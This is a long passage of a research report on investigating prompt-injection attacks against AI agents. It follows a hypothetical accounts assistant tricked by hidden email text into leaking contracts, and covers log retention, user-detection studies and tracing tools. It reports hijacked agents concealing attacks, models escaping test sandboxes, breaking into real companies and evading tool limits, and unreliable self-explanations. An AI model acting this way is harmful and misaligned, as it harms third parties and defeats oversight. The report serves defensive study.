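On a personal account, ChatGPT keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days. If the clerk had connected the work mailbox to a personal account, the company's administrators could not view the conversation. The company would need the clerk's help to see any of it, at a time when it might suspect the clerk of the theft.

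### A theft discovered after 200 days

Suppose the assistant sent the contracts on 1 March 2026, and the company learned of the theft 200 days later, on 17 September, when a supplier found that a competitor had its prices. The log was complete, and someone would now be willing to read it. The table shows whether the log would still exist.

| Retention period | Record of the theft expires | Situation on day 200 |
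|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 31 March 2026 (day 30) | Deleted 170 days ago |
| 180 days | 28 August 2026 (day 180) | Deleted 20 days ago |
| 365 days | 1 March 2027 (day 365) | Available for another 165 days |

With 180-day retention, the company would have been less than three weeks too late to read the log. If the supplier had complained on day 150, the investigator could have read everything.

With ChatGPT Enterprise, the detailed compliance logs would be gone by the end of March unless the company had been downloading them. The saved chat would probably remain unless the clerk had deleted it or the company had set a short retention period. Under a 90-day policy, the chat would normally have disappeared during the summer.

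With Claude Cowork, the retention period would make no difference, because the Compliance API did not cover Cowork on 1 March and Anthropic would have no central transcript to keep for six years. An administrator who exported the Claude audit log on 17 September would get entries back to about 21 March, but none would concern Cowork. The clerk's laptop might still hold the conversation if nobody had replaced or wiped it.

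The oldest parts of a long session's transcript can also expire while newer parts remain, because Anthropic applies the retention period for sessions on users' computers to each request separately. If an agent read a malicious email on Monday and sent files to the attacker on Friday in the same session, there would be a few days when an investigator could find the transfer in the transcript but not the email that caused it.

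A company that discovers an attack cannot restore expired messages by lengthening the retention period. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* warns that shortening the period schedules older data for permanent deletion as soon as an administrator saves the change.

### Why companies delete logs

An agent's log contains much of what its users read and write, which is a reason to delete it after a month even though old logs can be useful. The accounts assistant's log would include suppliers' bank details, staff complaints and perhaps a message from the clerk's doctor. Keeping it for years puts many people's privacy at risk for the sake of an investigation that may never happen. It can also draw the company into other people's disputes. OpenAI restated its deletion rules while responding to *The New York Times*'s demands for user data, and those rules allow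 it to keep deleted chats for longer where the law requires.

Logs are also attractive to thieves. Anthropic warns that its transcripts do not mask passwords, web addresses or personal data, and tells customers to treat them as sensitive. Someone who stole the key to a company's transcripts could read many mailboxes without hijacking an agent.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing sensitive identifiers as keyed hashes (scrambled values that only the holder of a secret key can reproduce) and keeping the full text in an encrypted store with restricted access. This reduces the damage from a leak. But hashes alone would not be enough to investigate prompt injection. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that a saved copy of an email is the one the assistant read, but they cannot recover the injected text from the hash if the email is gone.

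Cost is a weaker reason not to keep logs than it used to be, at least for text. The records in Shah and Kathrotia's tests averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand of them would need about half a megabyte. A very large operator with a million such runs a day would add about half a terabyte daily, plus the full text the records point to. Agents that work by looking at a screen are much more expensive to log, because a thousand screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. If a screenshot isn't saved, an investigator can't recreate it once the page has changed.

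A company could keep a list of tool calls, with recipients, approvals and times, for longer than it keeps whole emails, because the list reveals much less. From that list, the company could have seen on day 200 that the assistant had sent three contracts to a stranger. Without the email text, the investigator could still suspect prompt injection but would struggle to prove it.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

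Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants, assess people's credit or manage critical infrastructure, and some AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

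For most high-risk systems, the Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but it does not list the fields a log must contain. A provider could perhaps meet the logging requirement without saving every outside text the system read, which would leave an investigator without the injected text.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

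These rules would cover recruitment software that can be fooled by a hidden line in a CV, but generally not an assistant that summarises suppliers' emails. The accounts department could therefore keep no agent log without breaching them. Even if the rules did apply, the six months would have run from 1 March to 1 September, so the company could lawfully have deleted the record of the theft 16 days before it heard from the supplier.

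## Whether users notice that their agent was hijacked

If the clerk had noticed the theft on the morning of 1 March, even a log kept for only 30 days would have lasted long enough. The clerk was the only person working with the assistant at the time, and experiments suggest that people in that position rarely notice a hijack.

### What the user sees

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) assumes that users see only an agent's final answer. They don't see the text the agent read, its tool calls or its intermediate reasoning unless they open the list of steps that many products offer.

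In the clerk's case, only that list would have shown the search of the contracts folder. The outgoing message might also have appeared in the clerk's Sent folder, but people seldom check there for messages they don't remember writing.

### The Gray Swan competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed was the first large test of whether attackers could hijack an agent and hide the hijacking from the user. Gray Swan, a company that tests and monitors AI systems, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operated a screen.

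*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) used two automated judges to decide whether an attack had succeeded. One checked whether the agent had taken the specified harmful action. The other scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether it concealed the attack, and the answer had to score above 7 on each. Only 32 scenarios used both judges, although the paper presents both conditions as necessary for success. Two checked only the answer and seven checked only the action, so some of the 8,648 successes may not have been concealed.

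Most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the model also concealed it, so the success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% understate how often the models obeyed an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check on the final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely took the harmful action, and only about 24% of the cases where it did passed the check.

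Neither percentage applies to real crime. The participants were trying to hide their attacks, which many criminals may not bother to do, and some answers may have failed on a criterion other than concealment. Participants also knew more than a real attacker would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The second judge was a program, so the competition did not test whether a person reading the answers would have become suspicious.

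The models date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning off. Dziemian announced quarterly rounds with new scenarios and newer models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests are valuable because human attackers adapt to each model, unlike a fixed set of known attacks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of newer models in which Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of runs against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the machine. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.83%. The published results do not include how many of the successful attacks the agents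 revealed in their final answers.

### How often the final answer mentions the hijack

Lee and colleagues paired user tasks from the AgentDojo collection with injected tasks in 949 combinations. For each successful hijack, another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the injected action. The table shows results for two attacks that other researchers had already published, tested without defences. The last column is the third divided by the second.

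| Attack and model | Hijacked | Hijacked and not mentioned | Share of hijacks not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important Message, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.83% | 34.67% | 83% |
| Important Message, Qwen3-235B | 37.62% | 29.72% | 79% |
| Important Message, LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.02% | 11.80% | 54% |
| Important Message, GPT-4o-mini | 19.60% | 9.80% | 50% |
| ChatInject, Qwen3-235B | 17.07% | 8.22% | 48% |
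| ChatInject, GPT-4o-mini | 17.49% | 1.48% | 8% |
| ChatInject, LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32.14% | 2.63% | 8% |

On Qwen3-235B, Important Message hijacked the agent in 357 of the 949 cases, and in 282 of those the user would have read nothing about it. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, ChatInject succeeded almost as often, in 305 cases, but only 25 went unmentioned. Two weaker attacks each succeeded in fewer than one case in ten. Across all four attacks, the published rates imply that about 48% of 2,087 hijacks went unmentioned. This average depends on the mix of attacks and models, so the range from 8% to 83% is more informative.

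The researchers explain this by saying that a final answer tends to describe the agent's last action. The agent had stopped after the injected action in 71% of the hijacks that the answer revealed, and had returned to the user's task before answering in 68% of those it did not reveal. An agent can therefore leave a hijack out of its answer even if the attacker never asked for secrecy. The accounts assistant sent the contracts while it was partway through the inbox and then summarised the remaining emails, so its summary might have omitted the theft anyway.

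The study covers single exchanges with fairly old models, so it does not show whether a user might discover a hijack later in a longer conversation. The researchers compared GPT-4o's judgements with another model's and with human labels, but people did not check every condition. When an answer revealed the injected action, the user still had to read that part and realise something was wrong.

### People working with hijacked agents

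In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email. The researchers used indirect prompt injection in five tasks and tampered with the agent's memory or tools in the other four. In the email task, the agent sent private information to an outsider and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

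Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything when a general warning appeared once at the start. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25%. According to the paper, 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

The alerts helped most when checking was easy. In the cover letter task, they raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40%. In the email task, where checking meant working out which messages were genuine, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and those who missed the attack often reported trusting agents more afterwards.

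The paper gives inconsistent group sizes (about 100 people per warning in one place, but 183, 60 and 60 in another), so the differences between warnings are only approximate. Participants also handled invented data, and a clerk might take more care with an employer's contracts. On the other hand, a real product can alert users to suspicious output only if a detector has flagged it, and existing detectors miss many injections. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that research has become disconnected from how people really supervise AI.

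### Whether people check the agent's steps

A careful user could open the agent's record of its steps, but people find such records hard to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a Microsoft research agent that browses the web. The first group complained that the record was long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that made the result wrong. One participant, who wanted a pizza and two side dishes, believed the record when it stated that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart contained only two.

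The researchers then designed a clearer display that set out the requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. A hijacked agent's steps can also look reasonable, since accounts assistants routinely search folders and send messages.

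Putting more effort into checking an agent's work does not necessarily help users notice a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others.

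These studies tested ordinary mistakes, and there is no obvious reason people would do better against an attacker trying to avoid notice. Many users also never check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who used coding agents. Only 41 (20%) reported logging or auditing what their agents did, and accounts clerks are even less likely to do so.

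### Approval prompts

A request for confirmation, or approval prompt, would have protected the contracts only if the clerk had read it carefully.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

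Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. But records of real use also suggest that people approve prompts out of habit. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so the 97% does not by itself show carelessness.

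People with no software background did better in a study with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient, data or amount of money involved. Participants who had to approve or reject every action still allowed 96 of the 238 unrequested ones (40%).

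Much of that total came from a harmless phone call to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Excluding the call, they approved about a third of the unrequested actions, including 12 of 34 requests to read private messages. In Yan's study, the assistant overstepped on its own rather than because of a prompt injection, and some of its actions might have seemed helpful. An attacker could also make a request seem helpful, for example by presenting the outside address as an auditor's.

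Other participants wrote rules in advance, such as never allowing the assistant to spend money. Most chose to have the assistant ask each time, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions (67%) it asked about.

The difference between the two experiments may come partly from the prompts. Anthropic's testers had to interpret computer commands, sometimes after dozens of earlier prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing permission information because there was too much of it, or because they were tired or short of time. A clerk asked one plain question about sending contracts to a stranger would have a fair chance of stopping the theft, but probably a much smaller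 chance if the question came after fifty others that morning.

Experience and caution do not reliably lead users to check what their agents do. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), and differences in how much they used agents did not explain the gap. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

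Many users now see fewer permission prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. None of Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in this mode. The change may well prevent more hijacks than it causes users to miss, but if an attack gets past the automatic check, the user is less likely to have seen a prompt about it.

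### Harms that victims discover anyway

A victim who misses the hijack may still discover the damage. The table sorts common harms by what the victim could later observe.

| Harm | What the victim may notice | Whether it is likely to surface |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | A missing sum, or a supplier asking for payment | Usually |
| Deleted files | A missing file when someone next needs it | Usually |
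| A message sent in the user's name | A reply from the recipient | Often |
| Copied data | Nothing, unless someone uses or publishes the data | Perhaps never |
| Biased advice | A choice that turns out badly | Seldom |
| A stolen password | Nothing until someone uses it | Only after use |

Missing money usually gives someone a reason to investigate. If an attacker persuades an assistant to change a supplier's bank details, the supplier will eventually ask why the company has not paid. An inflated price is harder to detect. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a compromised travel assistant raised the price of a competing option so that users would choose a preferred company. Only 7.9% of participants who had received the general warning noticed anything. A real traveller would have received a valid ticket, with no missing money to trace.

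Users also tend to notice deleted files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Poor review by users contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. People could report these problems because they had seen the effects. But agents also delete files by mistake, so a victim who finds a file missing may blame the software without considering an attack.

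Copying data leaves the original in place, so after the theft, everyone who needed the three supply contracts could still open them in their folder. A company may learn that someone has copied its data if the thief demands money or publishes the data, but a buyer who used the contracts only to prepare for a negotiation would do neither.

Biased advice may be the hardest harm to discover because the user makes the final decision. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) tested whether an outside provider, such as a business whose information an assistant reads, could steer the assistant's recommendations. The provider could do so without seeing private data or gaining new permissions, and its preferred option was approved more often in all three test environments. A recruiter whose software has followed a hidden instruction in a CV likewise receives a normal-looking shortlist. If the person hired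 performs badly, the recruiter will probably blame an ordinary hiring mistake.

The theft of a password can go unnoticed for months before it causes obvious damage. By then, the victim may suspect a phishing email or a leak from another website, and have no reason to suspect an assistant that summarised some emails long before.

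## How investigators establish that a prompt injection was the cause

When the supplier complained on 17 September, the company knew only that a competitor had its prices. Suppose the trajectory log from 1 March has survived, and a search of the mail records has found the message sent from the clerk's account at 9.14 with three contracts attached. The investigator now has to work out why it was sent, and prompt injection is one of several possibilities.

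### Rival explanations for the leaked contracts

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Model error | The clerk asked the assistant to send something, and it chose the wrong recipient or the wrong files |
| Overstepping, with no attacker | The clerk asked only for a summary, and nothing the assistant read told it to send the contracts |
| Dishonest employee | The clerk typed the request, or the message left the clerk's mail program without any tool call |
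| Stolen login | A sign-in from an unfamiliar device or country, followed by actions the clerk cannot explain |
| Prompt injection | Text from outside asked for the contracts, and the assistant read it before searching the folder |

The recipient's address is probably the most useful clue. An assistant might mistakenly pick the wrong supplier from the mailbox, but it is very unlikely to invent the address of somebody who wants the contracts. The investigator can search for the address in the clerk's request and in everything the assistant had read before 9.14. If the address appears only in the white text of one supplier's message, prompt injection becomes by far the most likely explanation.

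Some of the explanations can look alike in the log. If a thief used the clerk's password to ask the assistant for the contracts, the log would show the request as the clerk's. A dishonest clerk who had heard of prompt injection could send the white text from a private account and then ask for an innocent summary. The log would look the same as in a real hijack, so the investigator would have to find out who controlled the sender's account.

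Ruling out prompt injection requires a fuller log than confirming it. A single email with hidden instructions can point to an attack, but finding no such email is weak evidence against one unless the log contains everything the assistant read. Transcripts may omit PDFs, and a web page may have changed since the assistant read it. An investigator who finds no injected text could therefore blame the assistant for a theft that an attacker caused. Investigators could also wrongly blame an attacker, because agents sometimes take unauthorised actions on their own.

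### Unauthorised actions without an attacker

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, used saved runs of three models on simulated banking tasks from the AgentDojo collection. In some runs, the researchers had added an attacker's instructions to a document or a transaction description. Using fixed rules about what the user had authorised, they classed 23 of the 694 completed runs as incidents and 394 as non-incidents, and left 277 (40%) unresolved. Of the 48 runs with no planned attack, 21 were unresolved, so the uncertainty did not come only from the attacks.

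Five of the 23 incidents occurred among the 262 runs in which no injected text reached the agent (about 2%). The other 18 occurred in two groups totalling 432 runs, where the text usually did reach it (about 4%). If the groups were otherwise comparable, about eight of those 18 incidents would have happened without the injected text, though chance could have affected such small numbers considerably. Finding an unauthorised payment and a malicious document in the same run therefore does not prove that the document caused the payment. Only three of the 23 incidents had a recorded link between the unauthorised action and a qualifying earlier input.

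AI companies also disclosed real cases in 2026 in which nobody had planted instructions. On 21 July OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs.

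Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the check found. Anthropic had told its models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had also told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

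The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These tests are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would email contracts to a stranger, because the models had instructions to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a more ordinary task. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on the police department's site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News'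 *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists other kinds of overstepping. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but an outsider who saw only the effects could easily suspect a human intruder or a hijacked agent.

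### How long discovery took

The table gives the dates for the incidents that Anthropic found in its own records.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Affected organisations told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Three break-ins found in the July review | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026, with one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 30 July 2026 |
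| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the two-month delay unacceptable. The police had not discovered it themselves. Their website had flagged the tip as spam, so no homicide investigator received it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about the July findings had not noticed the break-ins either.

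Anthropic had kept the records of the break-ins but had not reviewed them thoroughly enough. It began the July review only because of OpenAI's announcement, and found the three incidents by the next day. It missed the January break-in because, as it explained in September, its first scan had relied on an AI agent's search that overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

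The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Very few companies could search their agents' logs on this scale, and many would no longer have them. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 30 days, it would have lost the record of the false tip six weeks before discovering it.

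### Finding where malicious content entered

An investigator who suspects an attack has to find out how the malicious content got in, or it may cause harm again. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case involving GPT-Researcher, an application that researches a question and writes a report. A user complained that one report contained false information while others were correct. The application had used web pages and a knowledge base (a collection of stored documents).

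The analyst considered whether the model had made the information up, somebody had manipulated the web pages, or somebody had poisoned the knowledge base by planting content in it. Poisoning overlaps with prompt injection, but a planted document can do harm just by being false, without giving the model any instructions.

The trajectory log contained the user's question, the research plan, links to the pages visited and a list of requests to the model. According to the paper, the log was enough to rule out the first two causes. The same inference may not hold in other cases, because a list of links does not normally show what a page contained when the agent read it.

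The log still did not show how the poisoned document had entered the application, because it recorded broad steps, such as planning the research, but not the individual function calls that carried them out. A function call is one use of a named block of code. Cai and colleagues call the function call that first brings malicious content into an application the "compromise entry point".

To find it, the analyst examined the source code with taint analysis, which follows data from where it enters a program to every place it can reach. This found 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content. The analyst matched phrases in the log to the lines of code that had printed them and discarded code paths that could not have led to those lines, which left 1,518 calls. Inspecting them all would have taken hours, because for each one the analyst had to trace a variable back to its definition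 and check what kinds of file it could load.

Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten this search. It works in four steps:

1. Developers label the functions that exchange data with external sources, such as web pages and users, or with internal ones, such as memory and knowledge bases. A language model drafts the labels for them to check. In GPT-Researcher, 41 of 607 functions received a label.
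2. Origin follows the data through the code and uses the labels to sort other functions by their role, such as recalling stored information, assembling prompts or acting on the model's answers.
3. The analyst submits a query about roles. In this case the query was whether stored information could flow into a prompt, and from the prompt into the application's output. Origin returned 135 functions, only eight of which recalled stored information.
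4. The analyst picks a likely starting point and end point from the function names, and Origin returns the possible paths between them.

The user had said that the knowledge base was stored locally, so the analyst chose the function that loads local documents as the starting point. The end point was the function that writes the report as a PDF. Origin found four paths between them, including the one the malicious content had taken, and so identified the line of code that had loaded that content.

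Once investigators have found the line of code that opened the poisoned document, they still need to identify the document. If the application records which file that line opens, the user can delete the right one from among hundreds. Otherwise, the developers at least know where to add a log entry before the next incident.

Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight incidents in five applications, and an analyst using it found the correct entry point every time. Five incidents took two queries each, and the other three took four. The queries about roles reduced the part of the data-flow graph the analyst had to consider by 64% to 94%. Three existing code-analysis tools did much worse, confirming a connection in only one of 24 attempts even when given the correct start and end of the path.

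One of the incidents was a straightforward indirect prompt injection. SWE-agent, which fixes software problems, fetched a problem report containing invisible instructions and then made the software's user interface take 10,000 seconds to appear. Origin traced the change back to the call that had fetched the report.

Three incidents involving Quivr, a chat assistant, each happened in two phases, at different times. In one, a user added a compromised website to a knowledge base and received manipulated answers days later. The log of those answers would not show how the website was added, so an investigator also needs the log from when the user added it.

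The perfect score comes from a small test whose answers the researchers already knew. They measured how much of the graph the analyst had to inspect, but not whether Origin shortened the whole investigation.

Origin is also poorly suited to the supply contracts case because it is meant for applications whose code fixes the order of the main steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses each step, because the code alone cannot show which tool brought in the malicious data. SWE-agent also lets its model choose tools in a loop, but Origin could handle that incident because the fetching and the final change took place outside the loop. The accounts assistant decides which email to open and whether to search a folder. The investigator cannot tell from its code whether a supplier, a web page or nobody told it to send the contracts, and so has to rely on the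 trajectory log.

### Why a correct guess is not evidence

A trajectory log can run to thousands of entries, so an investigator may give it to a language model and ask what happened. Yun and colleagues tested how reliable such answers are. They took 64 cases from the saved banking runs, chosen regardless of whether an attack had worked, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna read the records.

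In one case, an agent opened a bill containing an account number and then sent money to that account. It gave its basis for the payment as "in-3", a label for one of its inputs, and a separate table listed "in-3" as the bill. Without that table, a reader could establish that the account number appears in the bill but not that the agent cited the bill, since "in-3" might refer to something else.

When Yun and colleagues withheld the table, 28 of the 64 cases no longer had a definite answer, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet gave that response in two cases and named a source without support in the other 26. Luna named a source without support in 21. The full records, which neither model could see, showed that Sonnet had named the right source in 22 of its 26 answers and Luna in 12 of its 21.

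Sonnet was therefore right most of the time, but an investigator who has only the incomplete log cannot tell the 22 correct answers from the four wrong ones. Only the table linked the label to the bill, and Sonnet did not have it. Its answer relied on what is usually true, for example that a payment cites the bill it pays. An attacker can exploit such an assumption by making a malicious request resemble ordinary business. A stronger model might guess right more often, but it would still lack the record needed to confirm its answer.

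Asking a second model does not solve the problem, because two models can make the same guess. In 11 cases, Sonnet and Luna gave the same correct but unsupported answer, and an investigator could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

With the table restored, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors in the 64 cases, with or without the table. When a case needed the missing table, the program reported the case as undecided. An investigator would do better to answer questions like these with such a program and use the model to suggest where to look.

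The study covered one simulated bank and no human investigators. It also removed the tables deliberately, so it does not show how often real logs lack them. Even a complete table can establish only which record the agent cited, and an agent may cite one document when another caused its action. In the accounts case, the assistant might give the clerk's request as its reason for sending the contracts even if an injected instruction was the cause.

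### Tracing an action to the text that caused it

Several research teams have built tools that search a model's full input for the text that caused its behavior. These tools generally need the problem to have been noticed first. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces answers back through long inputs, starts from an answer already known to be wrong, perhaps because a user, a fact-checking system, an injection detector or a developer flagged it. According to *PIShield* (2025), PromptLocate, a tool that locates injected instructions within a prompt, also needs the problem to have been noticed first.

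*AttnTrace* (2025) applied a tracing tool to an agent that works with health records. The researchers planted three malicious texts in the agent's memory, had it retrieve 50 texts, and used the tool to find those that had led to a harmful action. They report that the tool found most of the malicious texts (high recall) and seldom flagged harmless ones (high precision).

Two newer systems trace attacks through an agent's steps:

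| System | Test | Injection point found | Reconstruction of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentTracer* | 100 attacks, averaging four tool calls each | 94.0% | 93.2% precision for the path |
| *DriftNet* | 775 attacked runs | 98.7% exactly right | Exact hijacked steps in 97.0% of runs |

*AgentTracer* (2026) traces each suspicious tool call back through earlier ones to the point where the injected text entered. About 7% of the tool calls in its reconstructions did not belong to the attack. AuthGraph, a rival system, detected more attacks but was much worse at locating the injection. AgentArmor, another rival, recovered more of each attack but included far more irrelevant steps.

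*DriftNet* (2026) uses a model trained to label every step of a run. When the model failed to find the injection point, it had nearly always missed the attack altogether, rather than placing it a step or two away. An investigator would then see no sign of an attack and might close the case.

Both accuracy figures cover only runs in which an attack occurred. They do not measure how often the systems would wrongly attribute an agent's own mistake to a harmless email, which an investigator also needs to know. *DriftNet*'s test runs came from the same dataset that its developers used for training. In Fomin's work on classifiers, this kind of test gave higher scores than a test on unfamiliar data.

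*AttriGuard* (2026) distinguishes a hijack from normal work by the main reason for a tool call. In normal work, that reason is the user's request, and documents supply details such as an account number. In a hijack, the reason is a document. The paper warns that attackers can easily manipulate judgments based on plausibility. A better test is whether the assistant would have sent the contracts without the white text.

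### Running the agent again

An investigator can try to answer that question by repeatedly giving the assistant the same emails, with outgoing messages blocked. The investigator removes the white text in half of the runs. If the assistant tries to send the contracts in many of the runs with the text and in none without it, the text is almost certainly the cause.

Yun and colleagues tried a small version of this test on the only one of their incidents that qualified. They reran it twice unchanged and twice with the suspected text removed. The unauthorised action did not recur in any of the four runs, so the test could not show whether the text had caused it.

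Models often behave differently when given the same input, so two attempts are too few to rule out an injection. If an injection works 3% of the time, an investigator needs about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. One that works most of the time, such as Radware's ShadowLeak email, would need only a few runs.

Anthropic used reruns extensively to investigate the 2026 break-ins. Its researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model that had stopped by itself usually continued when they ran it again, so it may have stopped the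 first time by chance.

Those results also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. In September it acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now thought the reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. If investigators asked the accounts assistant why it sent the contracts, its answer might therefore give them a useful lead, but it would not be enough to establish the cause.

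To rerun the agent, investigators need the full text of everything it read and access to the same model. A company investigating a March theft in September may have neither. The vendor may have replaced the model or strengthened it against this kind of attack. The assistant could then ignore the white text in every rerun, even though it obeyed that text on 1 March.

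## Why AI vendors may not disclose flaws and attacks

Suppose the investigator shows that the white text caused the theft, and the company tells the assistant's vendor. The vendor can then decide whether to announce the flaw and, separately, whether to announce that someone used it to steal from a customer. Most of the evidence about vendors concerns only the first decision.

A researcher who finds a flaw can publish it without the vendor's consent, and outsiders can then compare what the vendor knew with what it told its customers. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for attacks, because the attacker, the victim and the vendor may be the only ones who know about them. A vendor that keeps quiet about a serious flaw might also keep quiet about attacks, although laws and contracts sometimes require a company to report stolen data but not a flaw it has fixed.

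### Comment and Control

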